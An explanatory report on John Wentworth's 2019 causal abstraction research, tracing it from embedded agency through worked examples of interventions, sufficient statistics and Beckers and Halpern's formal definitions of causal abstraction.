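# Wentworth's "Causal Abstraction Intro" and the start of his abstraction research

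## August 2019: why a theory of agents inside the world needed a theory of abstraction

*Causal Abstraction Intro* is a short post by the researcher John Wentworth, published on the discussion site LessWrong on 19 December 2019. Most of its content is in a video of about ten minutes, in which Wentworth explains how a coarse causal model can replace a detailed one and still give correct answers to chosen questions. The post matters mainly because of his later work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the structure of the world makes some coarse summaries far more useful than others and that many kinds of mind therefore learn the same ones. By the time of his podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he planned to understand agency through such abstractions.

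Wentworth started from a puzzle about agents, and turned to causal models because he thought the puzzle required them.

### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the puzzle with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He is smart enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is outside the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller or screen, and which action she takes is one more fact about her environment.

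Most theory of rational choice describes agents like Alexei. A well-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. An *embedded agent*, like Emmy, is part of the world it models and acts on, and is smaller than that world. As Demski and Garrabrant describe them, such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, can reason about and modify themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

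Being smaller than the world is enough to cause Emmy trouble. Bayesian learning starts with a full set of candidate worlds and rules out the ones that conflict with observation, but Emmy can't store even one candidate in full. She has to use high-level models, which contain tables and chairs rather than atoms. Demski and Garrabrant thought that standard probability theory gives a poor account of how such a model relates to a more detailed one. Emmy would have several models of the same world at different levels of accuracy and would have to rely mostly on the ones that take less computation, with no good rule for when to switch between them or how to translate one into another.

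Self-knowledge causes a different difficulty. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows its own program well enough to know that it will take the five. The usual way to evaluate the ten is to compute the expected payoff given that the agent takes it, but that event has probability zero, so the result is 0/0. Agents that reason by logical proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. Given enough time, it proves that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent never takes the ten, which makes any statement that begins "if it takes the ten" true by default.

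### Seeing a value and setting it

The agent wants to know what would happen if something *set* its action to "take the ten", regardless of what its program was going to do. Causal models give that question a precise form.

A *causal DAG* (directed acyclic graph) is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, together with a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes. Take three variables: air pressure A, the reading of a barometer B, and whether a storm comes, S. One arrow runs from A to B and another from A to S. Suppose pressure is low on 20% of days. The barometer reads "low" on 90% of those days and, being a poor instrument, on 10% of the others. Storms come on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of the rest. The diagram lets us write the whole model as a product:

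P(A, B, S) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(S | A)

If we know nothing about the day, the chance of a storm is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16. If we look at the barometer and see "low", the probability that pressure really is low rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and the chance of a storm rises to about 0.43. If instead we open the case and push the needle to "low", we learn nothing about the weather, and the chance stays at 0.16. Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, written do(B = low). It sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows into it, which removes the factor P(B | A) from the formula. Setting the pressure itself to low would raise the chance of a storm to 0.6, because an arrow runs from pressure to storms.

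Interventions are also defined in cases where conditioning fails. If the barometer never read "low", P(S | B = low) would be 0/0, but P(S | do(B = low)) would still be 0.16, because the calculation uses the arrows and rules, not how often the barometer reads "low". An agent needs interventions to be defined in such cases so that it can think about a bill it is not going to take.

A *query* is a question put to a model, either about probabilities ("how likely is a storm, given this reading?") or about the result of an intervention. Wentworth usually calls queries about interventions "counterfactual".

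### From small maps to causal maps

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (26 August 2019), Wentworth claimed that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. He said he was explaining an intuition, not proving anything.

Wentworth used "abstraction" to mean throwing away information about a system while keeping the ability to predict some aspects of it. For example, a box of gas contains a huge number of particles, but a few statistics, such as the number of particles and their average energy, are enough to predict its pressure very precisely. He calls the detailed description the *low-level model*, the concrete model or the territory, and the reduced description the *high-level model*, the abstract model or the map.

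Wentworth argued that an embedded agent's map has to leave something out because it is smaller than the territory. The exception is a territory with some symmetry that permits perfect compression, which he thought unlikely for most real systems. But a map that predicted nothing would be pointless, so the agent needs abstraction, which he defined as a way to discard information and still answer some queries reliably.

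His running example was a street map of New York City. It omits potholes, water mains, building facades and the width of the streets, and it still serves for questions about distance and about which streets connect. From there he drew up what he called the "simple" questions for a theory to answer, which in terms of maps come to this:

- Given a way of making maps, which queries will the maps answer? Someone who watches a cartographer at work should be able to tell that the result will be good for distances and useless for potholes.
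- How does a query about the territory become a query about the map? "How far is Times Square from the Met?" turns into the distance between two symbols, multiplied by the scale.
- Which queries about a territory can a much smaller map handle? Here Wentworth turned to trees. Things with bark and branches usually have leaves too, so a compact description of trees predicts a lot about any one of them.
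- Given a territory and a class of queries, how do we build a map that discards as much as possible and still answers them?
- Given a map and the queries it answers, which territories could it depict? Two cities that differ only in their facades could share a street map.
- How can people use several maps together? A builder deciding where to dig may need both the street map and a map of the water mains.

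Of these questions, the one about trees is closest to the later natural abstraction hypothesis, because its answer depends on how the world is structured and not only on what the agent modeling it wants.

Wentworth didn't expect exact answers to most of this. A logic gate on a chip treats 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both as zero, but noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output. "Tennis" has borderline cases. Statistical mechanics, particularly the physicist E. T. Jaynes's version, was the only field he knew of that measured abstraction without requiring sharp boundaries. One commenter raised a practical worry from game theory, where finding a near-optimal simplification of a game can take at least as much computation as solving the full game. Wentworth thought this was relevant because a small map is of little use to an agent that doesn't have enough compute to make it.

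The argument requires causality only once the agent has to make choices. An agent that maximises expected utility has to evaluate actions it may never take, and it can do so only on its own high-level model. The model must therefore support interventions, including interventions on the agent's own action. Wentworth drew three requirements from this. First, both the map and the territory should be causal models. Second, an intervention on the map should correspond to interventions on the territory, so that a plan that works on the map also works in the world. Third, the agent has to know which interventions on the map represent its own computations and actions.

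The street map is no longer a good example here, as Wentworth noted the next day in *Cartographic Processes* (2019), because the process that produces the paper map from the streets is a causal model, but the streets and the map themselves are not. For causal models at both levels, he used a room full of air. The molecules are affected by mostly the same things, such as the walls and one another, so we can merge them into one variable, temperature, and ask what affects that. His rough condition for this kind of merging was that the combined causes of the merged variables should mostly not overlap with their combined effects.

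A thermostat doesn't fit this pattern. The obvious high-level model has a single arrow from the temperature setting to the room's temperature. The underlying mechanism is a feedback loop of sensor, circuit and heater, in which the room and the controller influence each other. The single arrow gives the right answer only because the controller makes the room's temperature match the setting. Wentworth conjectured that every correspondence between causal maps and causal territories is some combination of merging and this kind of forced matching. He called the conjecture informal and gave an intuition for it, but no proof.

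When a reader asked whether a video camera counts as a map-maker, Wentworth agreed that maps need not be causal in general, and that recorded bits could be a map of something. He said agents were a special case because they optimise and reflect on how they make their own maps. In December he gave further reasons for using causal models. Garrabrant pointed to the same gap in AXRP's *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), where his main complaint about Judea Pearl's standard causal framework was that it works badly with abstraction.

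There is a good case for causal maps, but a much weaker one for the larger claim that solving abstraction will probably lead to solutions to the other problems of embedded agency. The proof-searching agent above has the complete source code of its tiny universe, so it goes wrong even though it has discarded no information. Interventions would help only after the agent had worked out which part of the universe is its own action, and Wentworth lists that as a requirement without explaining how to meet it.

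### Forecasts that change the traffic

A map inside the territory can also alter it. If Google's traffic map shows that one route through New York is clear, drivers who believe the map take that route and fill it up, which makes the map wrong. Wentworth also imagined a malicious version, in which someone at the department of transportation checks the map and closes whichever roads will make it least accurate. Demski and Garrabrant described a similar case, in which the builders of an unfinished road will see a map of it and build the road to contradict the map, so no definite map can be right.

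Wentworth suggested randomising. Say there are two equally good routes and a thousand drivers. If everyone gets the same recommendation, it defeats itself. If each driver's recommendation depends on a coin toss, about five hundred go each way, neither route is worse than the other, and no driver has a reason to ignore the advice. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a precedent for the idea, *reflective oracles*, which give random answers where a definite one would lead to contradiction and so avoid paradoxes about programs that predict each other.

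But an equilibrium requires a game, and Wentworth pointed out that nobody had defined this one or said how the map should be scored. He expected the answer to come from a theory of ordinary maps, which don't affect what they depict, so he wanted that theory first. It would provide a standard for what makes a map good, which the self-referential theory could also use. It would also describe map-making processes. An agent needs to recognise these in its surroundings to improve its own map-making or, in the application to AI alignment that Wentworth had in mind, to identify a human and work out what that person values.

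Demski doubted this order of work in the comments. He allowed that the simple case alone might lead to the right theory, but thought it leaves open too many tempting simplifications, some of which self-reference would rule out. He worried most that self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is. When a map has no effect on its territory, we can treat statements as true or false and measure uncertainty with probabilities, but self-reference might call for a different logic. Even where probabilities do resolve the paradox, "I don't know which route is clear" and "I must treat this as random because it depends on what I predict" may involve different kinds of probability. He suspected that self-reference might also change the question of what abstraction is.

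Wentworth replied that the worry was about the right problem, and that he was more confident than Demski that the answer would look like probability. He thought the field lacked an interpretation of probability that covered both uncertainty and strategic randomness. As evidence, he gave a puzzle about what you should believe after you roll two dice, look at them, and then forget everything about their sum while remembering as much else as possible.

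Another reader found a procedure. Suppose the roll was 3 and 5. For every possible sum other than 8, pick a random pair of dice with that sum, and include the real pair in the list. Wentworth added that each pair must be weighted by the original probability of its sum, so a pair adding to 2 gets 1/36 and the real pair gets 5/36. Your beliefs about the sum are then the same as before the roll, but you have kept some information about the dice, because the true pair's probability has risen from 1/36 to 5/36. The puzzle involves no other agent and no self-reference, yet the best way to forget still involves randomising your own beliefs. This shows that discarding information can be enough to produce randomness. As Demski pointed out, it doesn't show that the randomness in the traffic case has the same source.

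The two also disagreed about the role of learning. Demski held that a bounded agent can't be expected to get any single decision right, only to improve as it learns, so a theory should describe the learning. Wentworth wanted to understand "one-shot" agents first, systems that take in information, compute, and act toward a goal. He argued that people could see that cats pursue goals long before anyone knew cats had evolved. Demski thought the cat example overstated the case and that the neglected problems were more likely to involve learning. He still didn't think Wentworth was making a mistake, and told him to keep working in the static setting if he was making progress there.

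## December 2019: the video and the posts it retells

*Causal Abstraction Intro* is the fifth post in a series, *Abstraction 2020*, whose stated aim was a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency. The series began on 6 December, but by the 19th Wentworth thought its opening posts had introduced the subject poorly. He suspected that the written format was part of the problem, so he tried a video on similar material.

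The Long-Term Future Fund was funding the research. Oliver Habryka's *Payout Date* (2019) records a $30,000 grant to Wentworth to build the theory while constantly checking it against real systems. Habryka cited alignment researchers' response to Wentworth's posts as one of the main reasons for the grant.

Only a few readers commented on the video. One found it easier to understand than the earlier posts. Another hadn't watched it but would have read a written version. A third didn't mind video if there was also a written version, because anyone who wants to discuss a specific point in a video has to transcribe it first. Wentworth doubted that a transcript would help much, since he spends a lot of the video pointing at diagrams and drawing on them. Another reader liked the video but got little from its examples about circuits and fluid dynamics, and suspected that it only made sense to people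 who already knew some causal inference.

The reader who wanted a written version also asked why Wentworth was limiting himself to causal models, when many situations don't fit a causal DAG. He had left that question out of the video on purpose. In reply he pointed to *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* and gave four reasons:

- Causal models are well understood. We know what all the relevant queries are, and the models cover a huge variety of real systems. If parts of the diagram can repeat, they can also represent any computation.
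- They are the simplest kind of model with interventions built in, so results about them carry over to decision theory without much extra machinery.
- They are therefore simple enough to study but probably rich enough to show most of the features that matter for embedded agents.
- They encourage people to think about the steps of a computation and not only its inputs and outputs. Wentworth hoped this would give some protection against self-defeating predictions like the traffic map's. He described this reason as an intuition.

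These are good reasons to start with causal models. They don't answer the reader's worry about systems that a DAG describes badly.

### Keeping what the queries need

The series opens with *What is Abstraction?* (2019), which turns the informal idea of throwing away information into a definition. Take a low-level model M_L and a set of queries Q. The high-level model M_H keeps exactly the information in M_L that is relevant to Q and drops the rest. Wentworth represents it by the probabilities themselves:

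M_H = P[Q | M_L]

For a box of gas, M_L contains the molecules, the forces between them and what we know about their starting positions. Q contains statements that combine large-scale measurements, such as "the pressure is 12 torr, the volume is 1 cubic metre and the temperature is 110 K". M_H can be stored as the temperature, the volume and the number of particles, which carry the same information as a list of probabilities for every such statement but take up much less space.

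Wentworth had proved in September that a probability can serve as a map in the simplest case. Suppose we care about a single yes-or-no question q and have a large pile of data D. We work out that P(q | D) is 0.7, and then lose the data. Our probability for q should still be 0.7, so the number contains all the information D had about q. It is also the smallest such summary. Any other summary f(D) that keeps all this information must satisfy P(q | f(D)) = P(q | D), so we can calculate the number from f(D).

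Wentworth saw a flaw in the definition as soon as he tried it on other examples. When he tells a friend "I am going to play tennis", the sentence is a high-level model of the next few hours, but he could only describe the queries it answers as everything whose probability changes when the friend hears the sentence. He called this "cheating", because anything is a map of anything if we can choose the queries to suit the map. For example, a slip of paper with the number of red doors in Manhattan would be a perfect abstraction of New York if we only asked how many red doors Manhattan has.

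His answer was that some summaries are useful for far more than the questions we chose them for. He used the term *natural abstractions* for large sets of queries about a system that all need roughly the same information. For example, once we know a few large-scale facts about a gas, we can predict any other large-scale measurement, including ones nobody had thought of before. The low-level model, rather than our choice, determines which large classes of queries need only a little information. In this sense, Wentworth called natural abstractions a property of the territory. In the near future, he planned to look for natural abstractions that support large classes of interventions. Interventions aren't events with probabilities, so the definition had to be modified, which he expected to be tedious but straightforward.

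The red-door slip fails this test, since it answers almost nothing else about the city. But the post doesn't specify how large a class of queries has to be, or what counts as "roughly the same" information. *Public Static* (2020), Wentworth's more polished account of the theory, repeats the charge of cheating and adds that we need an efficient way to know which queries a high-level model can answer, without checking each one against the low-level model.

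### Does the best summary depend on what you want?

Donald Hobson objected in the comments that the right way to compress something depends on your goals. He imagined two friends who want to maximise the number of DNA strings whose MD5 hash is a prime number, and who call such strings "ana". (MD5 is a standard function that turns any string into a number that looks random.) Whether a piece of DNA is ana is a real fact that a laboratory could check, but the word is useless to anyone who doesn't share their goal. It would become useful if someone connected an ana detector to something important, or if a detective knew only that the culprit's DNA was ana. Hobson compared abstraction to music compression, which exploits the defects of human ears.

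Wentworth replied that this was "technically true, but less important than it seems", because writing DNA as a string of four letters helps with a very wide range of goals and the hash helps with very few. He also argued, more formally, that every territory has a shortest exact description, whose length, called its Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Someone who wants to discard information for a particular purpose can often reuse the methods of exact compression. For example, Huffman coding shrinks a text file without loss by giving common characters shorter codes. If we then throw away part of the text, the same codes still work well, as long as the remaining text uses characters at about the same rates.

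Wentworth conceded in his reply that goals matter and claimed only that some summaries serve many more goals than others. The DNA example makes this plausible, but he had no way to count goals, and the file example covers how to encode the text, not which parts to keep. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, described usefulness as a spectrum. The idea that objects continue to exist when out of sight is useful for nearly any goal in the real world, while the idea of a "Golgi apparatus", a structure inside cells, is useful only for some. He also doubted that exact description is ever possible in practice.

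A later question exposed a different gap in the definition. Suppose someone removes the unnecessary information, encrypts the rest, and provides the key only as the solution to an extremely hard mathematical problem. The result still counts as an abstraction, because all the necessary information is there. The definition ignores limits on computation, which is a serious omission for an agent smaller than its world. Wentworth said he had generally ignored these limits and expected a version of probability theory for limited reasoners to rule such cases out.

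### Averaging a sensor's readings

Five days after the opening post, Wentworth worked through an example small enough to check by hand. A medical sensor measures something about a patient, say resting heart rate, whose true value X stays constant. The sensor takes n measurements, M1 to Mn, each with its own independent error from the same source. The device averages them, picks up a little more error as it starts and stops, and displays a final estimate Y. In the causal DAG, arrows run from X to every measurement and from every measurement to Y:

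P[X, M1, …, Mn, Y] = P[X] × P[M1 | X] × … × P[Mn | X] × P[Y | average of the M's]

Since the device only uses the average, we would like to replace all the measurements with one variable. Wentworth did this in two steps. First he merged M1 to Mn into a single node that holds the whole list, which changes nothing except what we call a node. Then he replaced the list with its average, M. This second step discards information, and it leaves a chain of three variables:

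P[X, M, Y] = P[X] × P[M | X] × P[Y | M]

Setting the true heart rate X or the display Y works exactly as before. Setting M is less simple, because many lists of measurements have the same average. With three measurements, do(M = 70) could mean setting them to 70, 70 and 70, or to 60, 70 and 80.

The ambiguity doesn't matter here. Y depends on the measurements only through their average, so both lists give the same probabilities for the display. Neither list affects X, because the arrows run from X to the measurements. Every question about do(M = 70) in the three-variable model therefore has one answer, and it matches the low-level model. But some low-level interventions, such as changing only the first reading with do(M1 = 60), have no equivalent in the high-level model.

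The ambiguity would matter if anything else in the device used the individual readings. Suppose the device also had an alarm that sounded at any reading above 75. Readings of 60, 70 and 80 would set it off and three readings of 70 wouldn't, though both sets average 70, so setting the average to 70 would have no single effect on the alarm. In *Public Static* Wentworth suggested choosing the low-level state at random from those that fit the high-level setting. His example was a fluid. Nobody expects the usual equations to hold if someone pushes all the molecules of a small region into one corner, but a random choice is very unlikely to produce that arrangement. Researchers are still working on the problem. According to Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, most existing definitions of causal abstraction fail when low-level interventions with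 different effects correspond to the same high-level intervention. They proposed a more general kind, "projected abstractions", to cover these cases, and tested it on images.

### What the average loses

Interventions were the easier of the two parts to handle. The average keeps all the information in the measurements that is relevant to Y, but it may lose some of their information about X.

An example invented for this report shows how. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and take two measurements, each equal to X plus an independent error that is equally likely to be -1, 0 or 1. Each reading is then -1, 0 or 1 if X is 0, and 0, 1 or 2 if X is 1. When X is 0, three of the nine equally likely pairs of readings average 0: (-1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, -1). When X is 1, only (0, 0) does. So if the average is 0, the probability that X = 0 is 3/4.

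Someone who could see the individual readings would never settle on 3/4:

| What we know | Probability that X = 0 |
|---|---|
| The average is 0 | 3/4 |
| The readings are (0, 0) | 1/2 |
| The readings are (-1, 1) | 1 |

The pair (0, 0) is equally likely under both values of X, so it provides no evidence about X. The pair (-1, 1) determines X, because a reading of -1 is impossible when X is 1. Both pairs have an average of 0, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

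This makes no difference to someone reading the display, who sees only Y, because the high-level model still gives the right probability for X given Y. But anyone who wants to ask about X given the measurements has to go back to the low-level model.

Wentworth repaired the node by making it keep everything in the measurements that is relevant to X *or* to Y. In general, this means storing the average together with the full set of probabilities for X given the measurements. In the invented case, those probabilities take only three values, because a reading of -1 means X is 0, a reading of 2 means X is 1, and with any other pair X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are fourteen possible pairs of readings and seven possible averages. The repaired node needs nine values, because only the averages 0 and 1 have to be split in two. It is still smaller than the full list of measurements, and it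 always gives the right probabilities for X.

### Why a sum is often enough

With many measurements and a heart rate that can take any value, storing a whole set of probabilities is awkward. For some kinds of error there is no need to. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a known spread σ. The probability of the measurements given X is then proportional to

exp(−Σ(Mi − X)² / 2σ²) = exp(−ΣMi² / 2σ²) × exp((X × ΣMi − nX²/2) / σ²)

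The first factor on the right doesn't contain X, so it multiplies the probability of every candidate value of X by the same amount and cancels when we compare those values. The second factor depends on the measurements only through their sum. The sum and the number of measurements therefore contain the same information about X as the full list.

If X is still 0 or 1 with equal odds but the errors follow a normal distribution with σ = 1, the earlier pairs (0, 0) and (-1, 1) now both give a probability of about 0.73 that X = 0, because they have the same sum. With this kind of noise, the plain average was already the right summary for both X and Y, and Wentworth's first high-level model needed no repair.

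Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*, a concept Ronald Fisher introduced in 1920. Wentworth used it for a broader family, the maximum-entropy distributions, which involve as few assumptions as possible beyond a few fixed averages. For these, the sum Σf(Mi) is enough, where f may be a list of functions. For example, if the spread of a bell curve is also unknown, we need the sum of the readings and the sum of their squares.

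Wentworth told a reader that outside this family no simple statistic is enough and we have to keep the whole set of probabilities. This is slightly too strong, because if errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, the smallest and largest readings contain everything relevant to X, however many measurements there are. A standard theorem supports a narrower claim. When the range of possible readings doesn't shift with X, a summary whose size stays fixed as the data grow exists only for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve.

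The repaired node also allows us to put the individual measurements back into the diagram, as an effect of M:

P[X, M, Y, M1, …, Mn] = P[X] × P[M | X] × P[Y | M] × P[M1, …, Mn | M]

We can then use the model to answer questions about a single reading, such as how likely the first one is to exceed 80 if we set X to 70, but it still doesn't support interventions on that reading. Wentworth also didn't yet know how to interpret the last factor after someone sets M directly. The random choice he suggested in 2020 gives that factor an interpretation, because it amounts to drawing the measurements from that distribution.

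### Inside a larger model

Wentworth called the repaired version "natural" mainly because it still works as part of a larger system. Suppose an illness A affects the patient's heart rate X, and a doctor's decision B depends on the display Y. The measurements carry information about the illness only through X and affect the decision only through Y. A node that keeps everything relevant to X and Y therefore also keeps everything relevant to A and B, even if whoever built it didn't know about either.

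A node that keeps only the average has no such guarantee. In the invented case, suppose the illness is present 90% of the time when X is 0 and 10% of the time when X is 1. Given only an average of 0, the probability of illness is 70%, but given the readings themselves, it is 50% for (0, 0) and 90% for (-1, 1). Losing information about X therefore causes an error about A, and the error would also affect anything else connected to X.

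In general, a merged node has to keep the information relevant to its *Markov blanket*, the set of neighbouring variables that separates it from the rest of the diagram. So we can simplify one part of a large system by looking at the variables around it, without checking every query elsewhere. This also partly answers the charge of cheating. The modeler still decides which variables to merge, but doesn't have to list queries in advance, because the diagram determines which information is relevant.

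Electrical engineering relies on many such replacements, one on top of another. *Examples of Causal Abstraction* (2019), which Wentworth posted the day after the sensor example, lists the main layers from the bottom up:

- electric and magnetic fields, the most detailed description that engineers use
- circuits made of separate components, joined by wires that each have a single voltage
- digital circuits, where every voltage is either high or low
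- logic gates, each standing for a small group of components
- arithmetic units built out of gates
- number formats that drop some of the digits. Floating-point arithmetic drops the least significant ones and modular arithmetic drops the most significant, so 1,234 might become 1,200 in one and 34 in the other.
- software, which has layers of its own, such as the protocols that carry a web page across the internet

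Wentworth wanted to use the list as test cases for the theory. Sensors like the one above belong to a different group, in which the same component repeats many times. An intervention in these cases can change either a single component or all of them. This group also includes the simplest example of a map inside its own territory. When a device calculates a sufficient statistic, the result is both a variable in the causal diagram and a summary of the information the measurements contain about X. Wentworth found this the easiest setting in which to ask when a map can stand in for the territory.

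## December 2019 to January 2020: hard cases and formal definitions

When Wentworth simplified the medical sensor, the arrows kept their directions. The same is true of fluids, where molecules interact only with nearby molecules and the small regions of a fluid model interact only with nearby regions. In the post just before the video, Wentworth collected cases that break this pattern. Each contains a map or a controller, so a theory of embedded agents has to account for them.

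### Arrows that exist only in the high-level model

Suppose a town's streetlights run on a clock that calculates sunset from the date. The date and time determine how light the street is and, through the clock, whether the lamps are on. Daylight has no causal effect on the lamps, but a model in which darkness switches them on would work well enough for residents. Wentworth's controller example has this structure. Background variables B account for almost all the variation in X, and a controller with access to B calculates X and uses the result to set Y. The system then behaves as if the controller read X directly.

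The residents' model gets most queries right. It predicts that dark streets and lit lamps go together, that both change with the time of day, and that switching a lamp on by hand doesn't make it night. It fails when someone changes the daylight. If workers cover the street with a tarpaulin at noon, the model predicts that the lamps will come on, but the lamps actually stay off.

Wentworth fixed this by translating the high-level intervention on X into a low-level intervention on both X and the controller. In the town, "make it dark" would mean covering the street and resetting the clock. The model then gives the right answer to a different question. He thought the fix looked silly in the simplest version, where a map infers X and controls nothing, but more interesting inside a larger model.

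The thermostat's single-arrow model works better. It correctly predicts the long-run effect of turning the dial. It also predicts that the dial won't move if someone holds the room at another temperature, and that settings and temperatures normally match. But it can't be used to answer questions about the feedback loop that the arrow replaces. If someone warms the sensor with a lamp, the room gets colder while the dial stays where it was. The model can't predict this because it has no variable for the sensor.

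One of Wentworth's hard cases is a device that detects interventions. It compares several exact measurements of a hidden quantity and outputs 1 if they disagree. In normal operation the output is always 0, so a high-level model could replace the device with a constant. That model is right about everything we might observe, and it stays right if someone changes the hidden quantity, because all the measurements change together. But if someone sets a single measurement from outside, the device outputs 1 unless the new value happens to match the rest. With noisy measurements, the device has to look for outliers instead, and it misses some interventions.

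The detector works only because its design reflects the true causal structure, in which all the measurements share a cause. Wentworth left the parallels with decision theory to the reader. One is that an agent evaluates an action by imagining an intervention, and a detector in the agent's model could react to it even though taking the same action in the ordinary way would not set the detector off.

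### Intervening first or summarising first

The tarpaulin case shows how much depends on the way we translate interventions between levels. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues had published a general definition of causal abstraction in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) built a series of stricter definitions on it. Wentworth reviewed the 2018 paper in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* in January 2020.

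The definition uses two functions. One, τ (tau), maps each state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model. The other, ω (omega), maps each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. If X_L stands for all the low-level variables and X_H for all the high-level ones, the condition is

P(X_H | do(ω(i))) = P(τ(X_L) | do(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i

On the right, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the outcome. On the left, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. Both must give the same probabilities. Rubenstein and colleagues called a coarse model that meets this condition an *exact transformation* of the detailed one.

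As a small check, suppose a room has two heaters, H1 and H2, each off (0) or on (1). The temperature is T = 15 + 3×H1 + 3×H2 + W, where W is the effect of the weather, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The high-level model has two variables, the number N of heaters that are on and the temperature T = 15 + 3×N + W. So τ(H1, H2, T) = (H1 + H2, T).

If only the first heater is switched on, T is 18 or 19 with equal probability in the low-level model, and τ maps the outcome to N = 1 with T at 18 or 19. In the high-level model, do(N = 1) gives the same two outcomes with the same probabilities. Switching on only the second heater also translates to do(N = 1), and the two models again give the same result.

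If the second heater adds 5 degrees instead, switching on the first heater alone still gives 18 or 19, but switching on the second alone gives 20 or 21. Both interventions translate to do(N = 1), so no high-level model built on N can predict both results and pass the test.

### Ruling out convenient translations

Beckers and Halpern thought this condition was too weak. One of their examples can be pictured as a switch and a lamp. In the first model the lamp copies the switch, and in the second the switch has no effect on the lamp. Suppose the only intervention allowed in the first model is to set the switch, and the only one allowed in the second is to set both switch and lamp to the same position. The switch and lamp then match in both models, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though the switch controls the lamp only in the first. This happens because ω turns "set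 the switch" into "set the switch and the lamp", much as Wentworth's repair adds the clock to the tarpaulin.

They solved this by deriving ω from τ. A low-level intervention fixes some variables and leaves the rest open. Applying τ to every low-level state that remains possible gives a set of high-level states. If some high-level intervention leaves exactly that set possible, it is the translation. Otherwise there is none. In the heater example, do(H1 = 1, H2 = 0) gives exactly the high-level states with N = 1, so it translates to do(N = 1). But do(H1 = 1) alone gives the states with N = 1 or 2, and no high-level intervention leaves exactly those possible, so it has no translation.

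Beckers and Halpern then defined three kinds of abstraction, each stricter than the one before:

- A *τ-abstraction* uses the derived translation. Every high-level state must correspond to some low-level state, and the two routes must agree for every setting of the background factors, such as the weather. Agreement under one well-chosen probability distribution isn't enough.
- A *strong* abstraction must also support every possible intervention on the high-level variables. The modeler can't leave out awkward low-level interventions either: every one that has a translation must give a matching result.
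- A *constructive* abstraction is a strong one in which each high-level variable is computed from its own separate group of low-level variables. Some low-level variables may belong to no group, in which case the high-level model ignores them.

The heater model with equal heaters is constructive, since the high-level N comes from H1 and H2, and the high-level T comes from the low-level T. A grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels shows how an abstraction can fail to be strong. Let the high-level variables be the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too. Setting the first count can therefore restrict the second. The counts form a τ-abstraction if we always set them together, but not a strong one.

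The streetlight example also fails the strong test. Covering the street without changing the clock translates to "make it dark", but the lamps stay off. Wentworth's repair works only as a plain τ-abstraction, which lets the modeler exclude interventions that cover the street without resetting the clock.

### Does every high-level variable need its own parts?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps given "a few minor technical conditions". If they were right, any coarse model that supports all its own interventions would come from sorting the low-level variables into fixed groups.

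Wentworth thought the conjecture was probably wrong, because the parts of a high-level object can change. His example in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* was a fluid made of colliding particles. We can describe it particle by particle, listing positions and momenta, or place by place, listing the mass and momentum at each location. The two descriptions hold the same information, but the fluid model groups variables neatly only in the place-by-place description, because the particles that make up the density at one spot change from moment to moment.

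A student working with Frederick Eberhardt, who also studies causal abstraction, asked in the comments for a full counterexample. He too had first thought the conjecture obviously false, but each counterexample he tried had turned out either not to be strong or to contain causal loops. Wentworth then withdrew the fluid example. He wrote that it wasn't a τ-abstraction, which made him think the definition applied far less widely than he had assumed. One obstacle is that an intervention can only fix values, while setting the density of one region and leaving the others open would require placing some particles there and keeping the rest out without fixing their positions.

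He proposed scrambled variables in its place. The low-level model contains variables X1 to Xn, a random permutation σ, and variables Y1 to Yn, where each Yi depends on the X that σ assigns to it and on independent noise. The high-level model is the same except that the Y's are back in order. To set one of the unscrambled variables, we fix σ and set whichever Y it points to. Every unscrambled variable depends on σ, so they can't correspond to separate groups of low-level variables. Wentworth believed this met the definition of strong abstraction and asked readers to look for flaws.

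Fixing σ alone leaves every high-level state possible, so it translates to doing nothing in the high-level model. Yet it can change the value of an unscrambled variable by moving it to a position with different noise. The probabilities still match if all the noise has the same distribution, but Beckers and Halpern require agreement for every setting of the background factors.

Removing the noise fixes the flaw and leaves an example small enough to check by hand. An indoor sensor and an outdoor sensor each report "warm" or "cold". Two wires carry the reports, and a switch sets which wire carries which report. The high-level variables are the indoor report and the outdoor report.

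| Low-level intervention | High-level translation | Do the results agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the switch | Do nothing | Yes, both reports still arrive |
| Set one wire, leave the switch open | None | No test applies |
| Fix the switch and set one wire | Set the report on that wire | Yes |
| Set both wires to the same value | Set both reports to that value | Yes |
| Set the wires to different values, leave the switch open | None | No test applies |
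| Fix the switch and set both wires | Set both reports | Yes |

These rows cover every case, and every high-level intervention appears among the translations, so the abstraction is strong. It isn't constructive, because both reports depend on the switch. The conjecture as stated is therefore false, unless the unspecified technical conditions exclude systems like this one. Wentworth had also suggested a weaker version, in which the grouping may depend on the state of the low-level model. The wires fit this version, because each report has its own wire once we know the switch's position.

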